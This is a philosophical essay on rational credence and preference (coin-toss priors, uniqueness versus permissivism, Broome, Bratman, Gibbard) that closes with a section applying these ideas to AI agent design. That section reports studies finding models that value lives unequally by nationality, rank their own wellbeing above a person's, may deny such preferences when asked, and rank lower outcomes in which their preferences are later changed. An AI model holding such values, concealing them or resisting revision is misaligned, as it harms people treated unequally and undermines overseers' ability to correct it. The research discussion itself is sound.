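Four people watch a coin land heads nine times in ten tosses, then each gives a credence that the next toss will land heads. Nadia's is 0.83, Omar's 0.52, Pia's 0.50 and Quentin's 0.17. All four have the same evidence and obey the probability axioms. Quentin's credence seems perverse, like Otto's confidence in frogs, but choosing between Nadia's and Omar's is harder.

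The four started from different priors. Before the first toss, Nadia thought every possible bias equally likely, from a coin that never lands heads to one that always does (a Beta(1,1) prior). Omar was confident that the coin was close to fair (Beta(100,100)). Pia was certain that the coin was fair and the tosses independent. Quentin expected reversals, so each head made him more confident of tails on the next toss.

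We can reproduce all four credences with an urn of balls marked H and T. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and may add another ball before the next draw.

| | Balls at the start | Ball added after each draw | Balls after nine H and one T | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 1 H, 1 T | Same letter | 10 H, 2 T | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| Omar | 100 H, 100 T | Same letter | 109 H, 101 T | 109/210 = 0.52 |
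| Pia | 1 H, 1 T | None | 1 H, 1 T | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Quentin | 1 H, 1 T | Opposite letter | 2 H, 10 T | 2/12 = 0.17 |

A real urn could work in any of these ways, so each person's credences obey the probability axioms. No Dutch book works against any of these people, and under a proper scoring rule no other credences dominate theirs.

People with different priors can agree about what the tosses show. The record is about 40 times as likely if the coin lands heads 90% of the time as it is if the coin is fair. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by that figure. If these are the only two hypotheses considered, someone who starts with even odds ends with a credence of 0.98 that the coin is biased, and someone who starts with a credence of 0.001 ends at 0.04.

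### Treating possibilities equally

According to the principle of indifference, you should give two possibilities equal credence if you have no more reason to expect one than the other. Nadia and Pia can both appeal to this principle. Nadia treated every bias alike, while Pia can treat every sequence of heads and tails alike. Two of the 2,048 possible sequences of eleven tosses begin with the ten results they have seen, one ending in heads and the other in tails. If every sequence is equally likely, the next toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, whatever happened before.

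Nadia divides the possibilities by the number of heads in eleven tosses, from 0 to 11. She gives each number a credence of 1/12 and shares it equally among the sequences with that many heads. If the next toss lands heads, the result will be one of the 11 sequences with ten heads, each of which has a credence of 1/132. If it lands tails, the result will be one of the 55 sequences with nine heads, each of which has a credence of 1/660. Heads is therefore five times as likely as tails, so her credence in heads is 5/6, or about 0.83.

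The philosopher Rudolf Carnap pointed out in 1950 that Pia's way of dividing the possibilities prevents anyone who uses it from learning from experience. That is a good reason to prefer Nadia's, but it doesn't come from the principle of indifference. Carnap hoped to find principles that would fix a credence for any hypothesis on any evidence. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, calls the attempt heroic but says it failed.

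Even someone who agrees with Nadia about biases has to decide how to measure them. Suppose she spreads her credence evenly over the chance of getting two heads in a row, instead of the chance of getting one. Her credence in heads is then 2/3 before the first toss and 0.85 after the ten tosses.

### Known chances

The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1980 that credences should match known chances, a rule he called the Principal Principle. If you know that the chance of heads is 0.5, your credence in heads should be 0.5, unless you have information that makes the chance irrelevant, such as a report from someone who has seen how the coin landed.

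This principle can largely settle which credences people should have. Suppose the four learn that someone picked the coin at random from a bag of 100, of which 99 are fair and one lands heads 90% of the time. They should all start with a credence of 0.01 that they have the biased coin. After the ten tosses, that credence should rise to about 0.29, and their credence in heads on the next toss should be about 0.61.

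But in the original case they have no such information. The principle then requires only that Nadia's credence in heads be 0.9 on the supposition that the chance of heads is 0.9. Omar can satisfy this as easily as she can, and so can Quentin, if he thinks the chance of heads falls after each head, as it would in his urn.

In *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, Greco and Hedden (2016) imagine Robinson Crusoe wondering whether the berries on his island are poisonous. He thinks they all belong to one species, so the chance that they are poisonous is either 0 or 1, but he doesn't know which. He may still judge that 0.5 is the reasonable credence, and the Principal Principle doesn't settle whether he is right.

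### Heads and heals

Expecting the future to be like the past gives Nadia little reason to call her prediction the natural one, because someone who predicts otherwise can expect the same. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in the 1950s. He defined a thing as "grue" if someone first examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so someone could expect the future to be like the past by expecting all emeralds to be grue. They would then expect emeralds that nobody examines before that date to be blue.

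We can do the same with the coin. Say that a toss lands "heals" if it is one of the first ten and lands heads, or comes later and lands tails. Otherwise it lands "tads". Nine of the ten tosses landed heals. If Quentin reasons exactly as Nadia does, his credence that the next toss will land heals will be 0.83. The next toss is the eleventh, so landing heals means landing tails, and his credence in heads is therefore 0.17.

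Someone who had grown up with "heals" and "tads" would have to define "heads" as heals up to the tenth toss and tads afterwards. So we can't call "heals" contrived just because its definition mentions the tenth toss. For the same reason, Nadia can't simply say that her hypothesis is simpler.

Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, proves a general result of this kind. For any evidence and any two logically unconnected hypotheses, there is a language in which exchanging some terms turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence unchanged. If we exchange "heads" and "heals", for example, the report of the first ten tosses stays true, but the prediction of heads becomes a prediction of tails. So the evidence can favour heads only if we give some properties a special status before we consult it.

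Lewis thought that some properties, which he called natural, mark real similarities between things. Titelbaum replies that we would still need to find out which properties these are. Nothing we observe entails the answer, so we would have to ask which list of natural properties our evidence favours, and we can't tell what it favours without already having the correct list.

One response is that we can know the list without evidence. Another is that evidence does favour some hypotheses but we can never tell when. Titelbaum prefers to conclude that, in most cases, evidence favours one hypothesis over another only relative to something about the person judging.

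John Norton accepts in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* that scientists appeal to simplicity, but he thinks background facts provide the actual justification. We expect a coin to keep the same bias because we know metal doesn't change its shape after ten tosses. This seems right about coins, but people learned about metal from observation too, and to do so they had to assume that some similarities mattered more than others.

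### Waiting for more tosses

Perhaps the choice of a prior doesn't matter much, because evidence will eventually bring people's credences together. Savage proved a theorem to this effect, and the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general one in 1962. Roughly, if two people agree about which events have probability zero, each is certain that their predictions will converge as they share more evidence.

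Suppose the coin keeps landing heads 90% of the time. The four credences in heads on the next toss will then be as follows.

| Tosses so far | Nadia | Omar | Pia | Quentin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Nadia and Omar end up in close agreement. Pia never changes her mind, because she began by ruling out every bias. Quentin gets further from the truth. He was certain at the start that heads and tails would even out in the long run, so the theorem doesn't apply to him and Nadia.

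The theorem also puts no limit on how long convergence can take. If Omar's prior had been Beta(1,000,000, 1,000,000), his credence would still be only 0.50 after 10,000 tosses. Someone who expected heals would soon see the mistake, but we can define a similar word that switches at whatever later toss we choose.

The theorem is also of little use when all the hypotheses are false. Vassend (2019), in *Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference*, says this is common in science. The aim may then be to find the best hypothesis instead of the true one, and which is best depends on the purpose. For example, a hypothesis that fits the data well overall may not have the smallest maximum error.

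### Does the evidence permit only one answer?

Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence makes exactly one credence in a proposition rational, and permissivism is its denial. If "rational" just meant consistent, our four coin-watchers would refute uniqueness. Greco and Hedden, who defend uniqueness, therefore use "rational" to mean responding well to reasons. Broome uses it only for consistency, but he could accept their thesis if it were stated with a different word.

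Schoenfield's main argument for permissivism is that nothing seems to determine a single answer. Suppose that seeing enough black ravens makes it rational to believe that all ravens are black. If uniqueness is true, there must be an exact minimum, so that 28 ravens might be enough and 27 too few. She doubts that reasoning well would enable anyone to recognize such a number. General principles such as "infer to the best explanation" don't specify it, so defenders of uniqueness seem to have to accept many facts that nothing explains.

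Permissivists also point to experts who disagree, such as palaeontologists with different theories of what killed the dinosaurs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman observed that two people rarely have exactly the same evidence, since their experiences differ. Schoenfield answers that most of those experiences are irrelevant to the dispute. If knowing the layout of grocery stores in Ohio counted as evidence about dinosaurs, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more evidence than a philosopher who knows those stores.

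Greco and Hedden suggest that there may be one right answer even if it is indeterminate which answer that is. Alternatively, the right attitude may be a range of credences. The evidence about the coin might support the whole range from 0.52 to 0.83. But we could then ask why the range starts at 0.52 and not at 0.53. Indeterminacy seems a better answer to Schoenfield, because we are used to distinctions without sharp boundaries, though it does not help Nadia and Omar find out which of them is wrong.

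Greco and Hedden's own arguments start from what we use the word "rational" for. One use is to pick out people whose opinions we should adopt. Suppose Rosa did not see the tosses, and thinks Nadia's and Omar's credences are both rational responses to them. She can't adopt both. If she follows only people who weigh evidence as she does, she may adopt Nadia's credence and ignore Omar's. But then she treats Omar just as she treats Quentin, and calling Omar rational seems to make no difference.

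I don't think this argument is decisive, because we also use "rational" in other ways. Eder (2021), in *Explicating the concept of epistemic rationality*, distinguishes theories meant to guide people in forming beliefs from theories meant to assess the beliefs they have. Rosa might call Omar rational as an assessment. She might think the coin is worth discussing with him but not with Quentin, and still not intend to adopt his credence.

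Greco and Hedden's other argument comes from Gibbard's idea that judging what is rational is a kind of planning. Suppose you believe that the Democrats will win an election that you will have to bet on in a week. A pill would make you believe, without any new evidence, that the Republicans will win. You should refuse it, because you expect to lose money if you take it. That holds even if you think both beliefs are rational, which might seem to imply that you shouldn't mind which you have.

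Suppose Nadia could take a pill that gave her Omar's credence just before she used Gibbard's ticket machine. She would expect to lose about 0.05 on average by taking it, and Omar would expect to lose exactly as much by taking a pill that gave him her credence. As with Ruth and Otto, these calculations can't show whether Nadia or Omar started from the better prior.

Schoenfield can accept that both should refuse. Her version of permissivism allows people to have different epistemic standards, which are ways of forming beliefs from evidence that they expect to lead them to the truth. Nadia keeps her credence because Omar's credence is less accurate by her standards, though she can still regard his standards as reasonable. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that this reply doesn't explain why keeping one's own standards isn't arbitrary. Balin (2022), in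 *A Defense of Impermissivism*, also criticizes permissivism based on standards.

### Endorsing a way of forming beliefs

On Gibbard's account, someone who calls Omar's credence reasonable expresses norms that permit it. Gibbard's asparagus test raises some difficulty for permissivists. When Nadia asks what to believe if she is Omar, with his prior and the same evidence, she will expect a credence of 0.83 to serve her better than his. Asparagus is different because whether it is worth eating depends on whether the eater likes it, while the coin's bias is the same whoever observes it.

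Greco and Hedden draw a similar contrast. Someone who goes to the opera because she enjoys it has no reason to want to keep going to it if she comes to enjoy rock more. So they do not think their argument from planning establishes uniqueness for preferences. Nadia could still permit Omar's credence while expecting it to do worse, much as Ana thinks it would be okay to run the ward although she prefers to stay. But Nadia would need to explain why she permits an attitude she expects to mislead her.

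Hartry Field, in *Epistemology without metaphysics*, develops a related view he calls evaluativism. Influenced by Gibbard, he treats norms for belief as policies and denies that any policy is correct or incorrect in a straightforward sense. He still thinks some policies serve our goals better than others, though he doubts that any is best. Some may also be impossible to compare, like the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

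*A remark on Field's evaluative notion of Apriority*, a blog post about Field's *A priority as an evaluative notion* (2000), objects that if we want true beliefs, some ways of forming them are objectively better than others, such as believing whatever makes us feel good, because they lead to the truth more reliably. Field can agree, since he accepts that policies are better or worse relative to a goal.

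However, we need a policy to find out which policies are reliable. Suppose Nadia's method has predicted past coins well and Quentin's has predicted them badly. Nadia will infer that hers will continue to do better. If Quentin expects reversals here too, he will infer that his method is about to start predicting well. Field discusses this circularity and asks how norms can still change for good reasons. He argues in *Epistemology from an Evaluativist Perspective* that his view allows for fundamental changes even in how we learn from experience.

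Clarke-Doane argues in *Epistemic Non-Factualism and Methodology* that discovering an objective relation of support between evidence and belief would not settle which credences to adopt. Suppose the ten tosses support a credence of 0.83 under one such relation and 0.52 under another. We would still have to decide which relation to follow. A further fact about which one we ought to follow would not help, because we could define a rival kind of "ought" that favoured the other. Clarke-Doane concludes that we settle such questions by practical reasoning, though he does not think it follows that every choice is acceptable.

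Gibbard could welcome this conclusion, because he thinks that judging what we ought to believe is already settling what to believe. The argument is more troubling for someone who thinks the judgment describes a fact.

### Extending Broome's argument

Broome's argument that consistency depends on judgments about which differences matter was about preferences. What follows is an extension of it to credences.

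The probability axioms do not have the same weakness. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and defends this by saying that rain is a different thing when she is thinking about umbrellas. We can answer her without judging what is worth caring about, because either it will rain or it won't, and if she bets on both, exactly one bet will pay. So the view that consistency is enough is easier to defend for credences than for preferences.

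But Broome's argument does seem to apply to rules that go beyond the axioms, such as the rule to expect similar cases to turn out similarly. Quentin can claim to follow this rule, because he expects the coin to keep landing heals. To show that he is breaking it, we have to say that the difference between the tenth toss and the eleventh doesn't justify different expectations. This judgment resembles a requirement of indifference, but concerns evidence rather than value. Titelbaum's theorem supports the comparison, because it shows that we can't derive this judgment from the form of the evidence.

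### Could a policy settle it?

We can extend Bratman's account to credences in a similar way, though he developed it for intentions and values. Ana's policy fixed how much weight to give her family, within a range that her reasons left open. If the evidence about the coin permits any credence between Omar's and Nadia's, perhaps Rosa could settle on one by adopting a policy.

Such a policy would help a person avoid guaranteed losses. Suppose Rosa has no policy and uses Nadia's credence in the morning and Omar's in the afternoon, although nobody has tossed the coin in between. In the morning she pays 0.80 for a ticket worth 1 if the next toss lands heads. In the afternoon she sells it for 0.55, so she loses 0.25 however the coin lands.

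But Rosa's policy would not be evidence about the coin. Greco and Hedden imagine someone who thinks it would be hasty to conclude that all emeralds are green, and then discovers that she has generalized much more freely for most of her life. Her discovery is not evidence about emeralds. Ana's policy could settle what to do because no weight within her range was the correct one, whereas the coin's bias does not depend on what Rosa decides.

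Bratman's distinction between believing something and taking it for granted suggests a more modest use for policies. Rosa could remain undecided between credences of 0.52 and 0.83 but adopt a policy of pricing tickets on this toss as if her credence were 0.70. She would then refuse to buy a ticket for 0.80 in the morning or sell one for 0.55 in the afternoon, and she would not have to treat her decision as evidence about the coin.

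## What these accounts offer the design of AI agents

An AI agent with Otto's utilities and credences would pass any test of consistency. In *Revealed Rationality*, the MIT economist Andrews (2026) proposes such tests for language models, the programs behind most current AI agents, and suggests using the tests in training too. Andrews acknowledges that although a model that passes behaves as if it had a definite prior and utility function, "both could be terrible".

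Consistency tests appeal to designers because nobody has to supply the right answers. We can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent using only the forecasts, without waiting for the events that would show whether they were accurate. And because representation theorems hold in both directions, once a model's answers pass a full test of consistency, no further test of the same answers could show that they are inconsistent.

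### Turning a Dutch book into a penalty

Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.5, snow 0.3, and "rain or snow" 0.7, and the question rules out both happening. The last figure should be 0.8. Someone who could bet at the model's prices would buy a third of a ticket on "rain or snow" and sell a third of a ticket on each of rain and snow. The bettor would then make a profit of one thirtieth of a ticket's payout, whatever the weather.

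| Bet | If it rains | If it snows | If it does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells rain at 0.5 | −0.167 | +0.167 | +0.167 |
| Sells snow at 0.3 | +0.100 | −0.233 | +0.100 |
| Buys "rain or snow" at 0.7 | +0.100 | +0.100 | −0.233 |
| Total | +0.033 | +0.033 | +0.033 |

Andrews defines the model's penalty as the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee in this way. The total stake can't exceed 1, since otherwise the bettor could multiply the profit without limit.

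Finding the largest profit is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. The unknowns are the stakes b₁, b₂ and b₃ (negative for tickets the bettor sells) and the guaranteed profit z. If the model's probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the software makes z as large as it can while meeting two conditions:

- b₁(t₁ − p₁) + b₂(t₂ − p₂) + b₃(t₃ − p₃) ≥ z in every possible state, where each t is 1 if that event happens in the state and 0 if it doesn't
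- |b₁| + |b₂| + |b₃| ≤ 1

The penalty is zero exactly when the probabilities obey the axioms, and otherwise equals the smallest adjustment that would make them do so. If we move each of the three probabilities by 0.033, to 0.467, 0.267 and 0.733, they add up, and no smaller adjustment would work. Since the penalty shrinks gradually as the probabilities get closer to obeying the axioms, a developer can use it as a training signal.

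A similar test works for choices. Suppose a model has $12 to spend on fruit. When apples cost $1 and oranges $2, it buys 2 apples and 5 oranges. When the prices are swapped, it buys 5 apples and 2 oranges. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $9, so the two choices suggest opposite preferences. The economist Sydney Afriat devised an index that scores this pair at 9/12, or 0.75, where 1 means perfect consistency. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, averaged above 0.997 on choices like these, higher than human subjects did. The test was fairly easy, with only two goods and a limited number of budgets.

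A model could pass both tests and still make choices that don't depend on the probabilities it stated. Andrews describes a third test, which checks whether one prior and one utility function together explain a set of investments, but found no case of anyone running it on a language model.

Training can reduce inconsistency. In one experiment that Andrews cites, rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also made its forecasts more consistent, although consistency wasn't part of the reward. We can't expect training for consistency to make forecasts more accurate. Otto's credences already have an inconsistency penalty of zero, so training that lowers the penalty wouldn't change them.

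### Consistent preferences, objectionable values

Some models' preferences are already fairly consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and combined the results.

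They then fitted a utility function that allows for some noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model picks x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes are 1 unit apart and each has a variance of 0.5, for example, the model should pick the better one about 84% of the time. The larger the model, the better such a function predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle like the recruit's. Random answers would produce circles in 25%. The largest models also tended to choose what they ranked highest when they could answer freely. Asked which painting they would save from a burning museum, for instance, they named their top-ranked option in over 60% of such questions.

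The content of these preferences was less reassuring. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare different numbers of lives in different countries, fitted a curve for each country and calculated the implied exchange rates. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

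The extent of the consistency is uncertain. Andrews calls the original finding contested and cites later stress tests that found a good deal of inconsistency. The method also can't distinguish indifference from a gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, since a model in either state might divide its answers evenly. But if the finding holds, it illustrates Andrews's warning well, because the exchange rates come from a model whose choices fit a utility function.

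### One belief, inconsistent numbers

Two 2026 studies of probabilities seem to conflict. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They asked it each question 16 times and measured its confidence as the share of answers that agreed. They compared its confidence on two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of *Casablanca* born?", with its confidence on the second step alone, "Where was Michael Curtiz born?" Anyone who answers the longer question correctly can also answer the shorter one, so confidence in the longer one should never be higher, but it was in 31% of cases.

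They also asked the model how sure it was, and it nearly always gave probabilities close to 1, even for competing answers to the same question. These probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum was off by about 5 on average.

As Matta and colleagues point out, a violation may come from the model's beliefs or from the way we measure them. They attribute the 31% to the beliefs, but their evidence doesn't settle this. By their standard, we can attribute violations to the beliefs only if the measure gives the same result when we reword a question, and rewording changed the result by 0.16 on average. With only 16 answers, violations can also arise by chance. If a model had a true confidence of 0.7 in both questions, the longer one would score higher about 42% of the time.

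Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found much more order. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts about the same unknown fact, three requesting its probability and 13 requesting a decision. Some of the decision prompts described the same problem in different words. A model might be told that it should act if the probability was above 1/3, that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a winning bet gained two points and a losing bet lost one.

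Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers in a case. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula was

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z),

with β above zero, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. They fitted the formula on some cases, then used part of a model's answers in new cases to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Asking for a single probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models were harder to predict, and many needed a higher probability before they would act if the prompt described the action as a bet.

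Both sets of results can be correct, because a model's beliefs can be consistent even when the numbers it gives for them are not.

| Patient | Hidden number | Stated chance of disease | Stated chance of no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Someone who knew the hidden number could predict both statements, but a bettor could still make a Dutch book against every row. Smolin and Wilder compared answers about one event at a time, while Matta and colleagues compared answers to logically related questions. The studies also used different models, and Smolin and Wilder's formula allows for random variation in each answer. As Zynda showed for the sailor, orderly choices can come from degrees of belief that aren't probabilities.

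### Does a model have to be rational?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that norms of rationality don't apply to some language models, just as they don't apply to a toaster. A belief is defective if it is false, which distinguishes believing from imagining. But a model that has only learned to predict text does its job well when it predicts the text, and text from the internet is full of contradictions. On their view, such a model has no beliefs, so we can't fault it for inconsistent ones.

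Further training can change this if developers reward a model for truthful answers. Its internal states then acquire the function of being true, consistency becomes a reasonable demand, and Joyce's accuracy argument applies to the model as it does to people. Hofweber and colleagues also take a model's credence in p to be the total probability of all the ways it could agree when asked "Is it the case that p?", divided by the total probability of its agreeing or disagreeing. If the model would agree with probability 0.6, disagree with probability 0.2 and otherwise change the subject, its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

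They doubted in 2024 that norms for revising beliefs applied to models yet, because it was unclear what would count as a model's evidence. This seems less of an obstacle for an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and changes its diagnosis. A harder problem is that human raters reward what they believe to be true, and they are sometimes wrong. The argument also covers only beliefs, which can be judged by whether they are true. It doesn't explain what would make a model's preferences defective.

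### What preferences leave out

Many developers have trained models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, software learns to predict which ones they like, and developers train the model to produce answers that the software scores highly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this approach inherits a limitation of expected utility theory, which covers how an agent should pursue its preferences but not which preferences are acceptable. The theory doesn't explain, for example, why human and animal lives matter or when a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency. People usually have reasons for their preferences, but a record of which answer someone liked doesn't include those reasons.

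In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most rely on preferences instead of defining values. They found the papers by looking for work that cited four influential papers on learning from human feedback, so the sample probably leans towards that approach.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning from preferences for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, because people usually know how to weigh price against quality when they shop. For more general systems, they propose standards that suit the system's role, such as being a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system could agree on. A good assistant might refuse to help its user defraud someone, however strong the user's preference.

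This raises the question of how to choose the standards and how an agent should use them. Bratman helped design an AI architecture, but Broome and Gibbard did not write for engineers, so the rest of this section applies their ideas to a problem they did not set out to solve.

### Bratman: deciding when to reconsider

In "Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning" (1988), Bratman and two AI researchers at SRI International, David Israel and Martha Pollack, presented a design for an agent with limited time to think. One part of the agent generates ways to carry out its existing plans, and another identifies new opportunities. All of these options then go through a filter.

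```
New option
├─ fits the existing plans → consider it
└─ conflicts with them
   ├─ triggers the override → consider it anyway
   └─ doesn't trigger it → ignore it
```

Suppose Ruth's software agent has booked her trip to Edinburgh and then receives 200 travel offers. Fully comparing each one with her plans would take three minutes, or ten hours for all of them. If the agent fully compares only the 15 that fit the plan and the 5 that conflict with it but trigger the override, it needs an hour. It might miss a bargain among the other 180. The designer controls that risk by choosing what triggers the override, such as a saving of more than £100 or a warning about the railway line.

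A sensitive override makes an agent cautious, and an insensitive one makes it bold. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared the two kinds of agent in a simulated world in 1991. Bold agents did well when the world changed slowly, but cautious ones did better when it changed fast. This fits Bratman's view that we should judge habits of reconsidering by how well they serve the agent's ends.

Programmers have since built many belief-desire-intention systems, which separately store an agent's information, its goals and the plans it has committed to. A typical system repeatedly notes what has happened, searches a library for plans that might help, commits to some of them, carries out the next step, and drops any goal it has achieved or can no longer achieve. In most such systems, programmers write the library, and the agent doesn't learn from experience.

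Rao and Georgeff (2013), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, first presented in 1991, connect this design to decision theory. In their example, Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives, can keep his seat, run for the Senate or retire. Keeping his seat is certain and has a payoff of 200. Running for the Senate has a payoff of 300 if he wins and 100 if he loses, so he should run if his chance of winning is above one half.

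Phil knows that he could retire, but retirement isn't among his goals, so it has no payoff and never enters the calculation. His current intentions also limit what he considers. Rao and Georgeff show how an agent can form an intention from beliefs, goals and payoffs, but the goals and payoffs have to come from outside this procedure. If Otto had written Phil's payoffs, the same procedure would have served Otto's aims.

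Bratman's account of valuing suggests that an AI agent could settle some of the weights it gives to competing aims by adopting a policy, as Ana did with her family and career. Without such a policy, it might design a project for speed on Monday and rebuild it for safety on Tuesday.

Credences can also vary from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder let two models reason about a case several times before giving a probability. About half of the variation in their probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning. Several copies of a model working on one project could therefore each act on a different estimate. Bratman's distinction between believing something and taking it for granted would help, because the copies could all plan on the same figure without treating it as new evidence.

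Bratman's argument from self-governance is harder to apply, because a company that sells an AI assistant may want users to govern it rather than have it govern itself. In that case, the assistant's plans should be stable against distractions but easy for the right people to change, and a user's instruction to stop would always trigger the override.

### Broome: saying which differences matter

Anyone who tests a model for consistency has to decide which questions count as the same. Andrews counts it as a violation if rewording a question changes the model's answer. But he would not compare a model's answers as a weather forecaster with its answers in another role, because it isn't clear that they should agree. Mazeika and colleagues swap the order of the options, so they would classify a model that always picked the first one as indifferent between all of them.

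These sensible decisions are judgments of the kind Broome describes. A model's preferences may change with a difference in role but should not change with a difference in wording. A designer following Broome would write such judgments down and make them about outcomes as well as the wording of questions.

A consistency test could detect some objectionable values if the designer added a requirement of indifference, such as that a person's nationality makes no difference to the value of saving their life. GPT-4o's exchange rate of ten to one involves no contradiction by itself, but it would be inconsistent with this requirement.

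| Comparison | What the model must prefer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One Japanese life or two American lives | One Japanese life | Its exchange rate |
| Two American lives or one American life | Two American lives | More lives are better |
| One American life or one Japanese life | Neither | The requirement of indifference |

The first two rows and transitivity imply that the model prefers one Japanese life to one American life, which contradicts the last row. Software can find this inconsistency without anyone labelling each answer as right or wrong. A developer could make many such tests from one requirement by changing the countries and the numbers.

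Agreeing on the requirements would be harder. Nationality seems irrelevant to the value of a life, but it may affect whom a Japanese health agency should treat first. People also disagree about whether to favour the young over the old when medicine is scarce. A written list would let people see which judgments a system relies on and object to them, though it would not resolve these disagreements.

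A designer can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a difference that matters. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who want the same rare orange. If "dividing the orange" is treated as a single option, whatever one gains the other loses. But the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so giving the seeds to one and the rind to the other suits both.

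London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, an agent can expect to gain by drawing such distinctions before it acts. Suppose the arborist assigns a value of 5 to dividing the orange because she thinks she is equally likely to get a part worth 8 to her or a part worth 2. If she works out which part is worth 8, she can propose the division that gives her that part. London and Mohseni conclude that rational choice has two stages, "refine, then maximize".

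Their theorem shows the value of drawing distinctions but does not limit which ones an agent may draw. The dean's recruit also refined her options, and she used the distinctions to excuse her circular preferences. An agent that refines its options therefore still needs something like Broome's requirements.

### Gibbard: norms an agent can apply and revise

An agent that is unsure what to do could use Gibbard's distinction between doubts about the facts and doubts about norms. If it doubts the facts, like Ben, who didn't know whether Ana was ill, it should look for more information. If it doubts the norms, like Carla, who didn't know how much illness excuses, it should perhaps ask the people it works for. A single utility function, with all the norms already built into the numbers, makes it hard to tell which kind of doubt an agent has.

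Gibbard also distinguishes acts that norms require from acts they merely permit. A developer who trains a model to prefer one polite answer to another may not want it to treat the less preferred one as forbidden.

Some tools from logic can help agents apply norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest argumentation frameworks, which record which arguments defeat which others. For example, a hospital's agent might use one when deciding whether to give a doctor a patient's file.

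1. The agent should send the file, because the doctor asked for it.
2. It should not send the file, because the file is private.
3. Privacy is no objection here, because the patient has consented.

The patient's consent defeats the privacy objection, which would otherwise defeat the argument for sending the file. Nothing defeats the argument from consent, so the agent should send the file. If the patient withdraws consent, the privacy objection stands and the agent should not send it. The software can compute these conclusions, but someone has to judge that consent defeats a privacy objection.

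Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested formal methods partly because they doubted that language models could learn to reason reliably by imitating people. Models have since become much better at long chains of reasoning, which weakens this argument. But software that checks mathematical proofs cannot check the premises of a moral argument, and a model could reason flawlessly from Caligula's premises.

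The AI company Anthropic has tried a less formal method. In "Teaching Claude Why" (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues describe experiments on older versions of Claude, its language model. When they trained a model to give people advice about ethical dilemmas, it almost stopped misbehaving in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas of its own. Training models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, also helped. Training on cases like those in the test raised scores on that test but did not improve results in separate audits.

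In Gibbard's account, accepting a norm involves both speaking up for it and being guided by it. In these experiments, training the model to give advice, which resembles speaking up for norms, also changed how it acted. This doesn't establish that Claude accepts norms in Gibbard's sense, since a simpler explanation is that advice covers a wider range of situations than the test cases do. The experiments also don't show that the norms in the constitution are the right ones, since a company could presumably write a persuasive constitution for worse norms.

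An agent that revised its norms in discussion, as Gibbard thinks people should, could correct its designers' mistakes, but it could also talk itself out of good norms. As with the coherent anorexic, much would depend on its norms about whose objections to take seriously. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rank outcomes in which the models' own preferences had later reversed. Larger models ranked these outcomes lower, especially when the reversals affected strong preferences. The researchers stress that this is not evidence that models resist change, but a designer who wanted revisable norms would have to watch for such resistance.

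### Is good behaviour enough?

Many engineers would say they need agents that behave well, and that a theory of justification is a distraction. This seems right for many tasks. A program that sorts photographs doesn't need a view about what makes a preference rational, and its developers can test it by checking how well it sorts them. Kutasov and colleagues also judged their training on reasons by how the models behaved, and few developers would have wanted that training if it had made no difference to behaviour.

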